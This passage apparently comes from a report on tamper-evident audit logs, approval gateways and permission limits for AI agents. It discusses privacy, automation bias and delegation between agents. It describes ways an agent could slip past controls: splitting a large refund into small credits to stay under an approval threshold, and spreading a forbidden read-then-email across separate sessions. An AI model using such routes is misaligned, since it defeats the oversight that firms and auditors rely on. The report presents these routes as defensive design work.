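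A firm can avoid most of this by writing each entry to a fast store nearby, letting the action proceed, and publishing the hash later. Agent Flight Recorder treats the blockchain this way, so actions continue when the chain is unavailable. The firm still has to decide what happens when the nearby store fails. Stopping the agent is reasonable when it is about to send an email, which nobody can unsend, but may be excessive when it is reading an internal file.

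Unfinished tasks may be a bigger problem than the delay. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, Muruaga's gateway reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approvals, and by 13.9 points when it refused anything that needed approval. The gateway's rules cause these losses, so a firm that only wanted a record could avoid them by logging calls without blocking any.

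### Sensitive data

A detailed record of every action can expose sensitive information. Brömme recommends keeping the content in the firm's own storage and sending only hashes outside. The firm would record high-impact events, such as approvals and data transfers, individually and routine events in batches. This saves money and protects privacy, but the record has to cover every event that the firm's claims cover. If the firm leaves out small attachments as low-risk, for example, it can no longer support a claim about every email with an attachment.

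A hash doesn't always hide the data it was made from. Anyone can hash a list of likely email addresses and look for a match, so the firm should add a secret random value to each address before hashing it.

Privacy law may also require the firm to delete personal data from a log designed to prevent alteration. In Kodathala's design, the firm can erase the encrypted content of an old entry and keep its hash and the decision, so an auditor can still verify the chain. Agent Flight Recorder gives each event its own key, so the firm can disclose events selectively. But the key for the whole batch can regenerate the event keys, so the firm has to destroy or replace that batch key to erase an event. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European privacy law.

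Erasure also limits the audit. Once the recipient field is erased, the auditor can confirm that the firm made a decision about an email but can't check whether it met P-7. The firm should keep the fields that its claim depends on until the audit period ends.

### Too many approvals

Zhao's concern about automation bias applies to all of these designs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* warns that people rubber-stamp requests when they receive too many with too little context, and it treats designing good requests as an unsolved problem. An auditor would then find a valid approval for every action but could not tell that nobody had considered the requests.

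One solution is to ask for approval less often. Muruaga's gateway scores each action on how irreversible it is, how much damage it could do and how sensitive the data is, and requires approval only when the score is above a threshold. In Ganesan's design, the person signs a mandate once and is asked again only for listed actions. For P-7, a mandate that says "may email the lawyer" is too loose, so the firm would need one that lists the documents in the batch.

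Thresholds and batches can be abused. A customer-service agent that needs approval for large refunds could issue several small credits instead. The five-plane design counters this by attaching the approval requirement to the power to pay out money, whatever the tool or amount. Muruaga uses running totals, so an agent with a budget of two transfers can't make a third. Neither method ensures that the approver reads the requests, and Ganesan says only user studies can show whether people read them.

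### Several agents

When one agent hands a task to another, the record has to show that the second agent didn't gain authority on the way. Muruaga describes a permission as four sets: the resources R an agent may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that it may not make. The second agent receives:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

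When one agent delegates to another, the second agent may use only what both the first agent's permission and its own role allow, and it inherits every prohibition from both. Suppose an email agent may read the case and billing folders, and it delegates to an agent whose role covers the case and personnel folders. The second agent can read only the case folder. The gateway computes these permissions, so neither agent can widen them. The gateway made the expected decision in all 99 test scenarios, which had chains of two to eight handoffs. The five-plane design and Agent Authenticator follow the same principle.

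The method has two gaps. Muruaga's gateway tracks combinations only within a session, so an agent could read a confidential file in one session and email it in another. The rule also works only where one gateway controls the whole chain. When the second agent belongs to another company, each company has its own records. Agent Flight Recorder can store the hash of the first agent's log event that led to the handoff, which lets an auditor follow the link if both companies hand over their logs. The five-plane design leaves open how to keep one verifiable record across organizations, so the companies would have to agree on access to the logs by contract.

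### An order of choices

For a firm like the one in the example, a sensible order would be:

1. Write down the claim and list every route by which the agent could act against it. For P-7, that includes browsers and scripts as well as the mail tool.
2. Secure the receiving service's log, with the recipient and the file's hash, and give the agent its own account or key. The firm probably has most of this log already.
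3. Have the authorization server record approvals, with the same recipient and hash. Use one grant for a batch where the documents belong together.
4. Take passwords and keys away from the agent and keep them at a tool gateway or signing device. Block the other routes, then let the agent try to send a test email around the controls.
5. Send a regular hash of each log to the auditor, a timestamp authority or a transparency log. Pay for a blockchain only if the people who may need convincing can't agree on any of these.
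6. Consider a new record format last. It can save an auditor time in joining the logs, but it can't supply an approval that nobody recorded.
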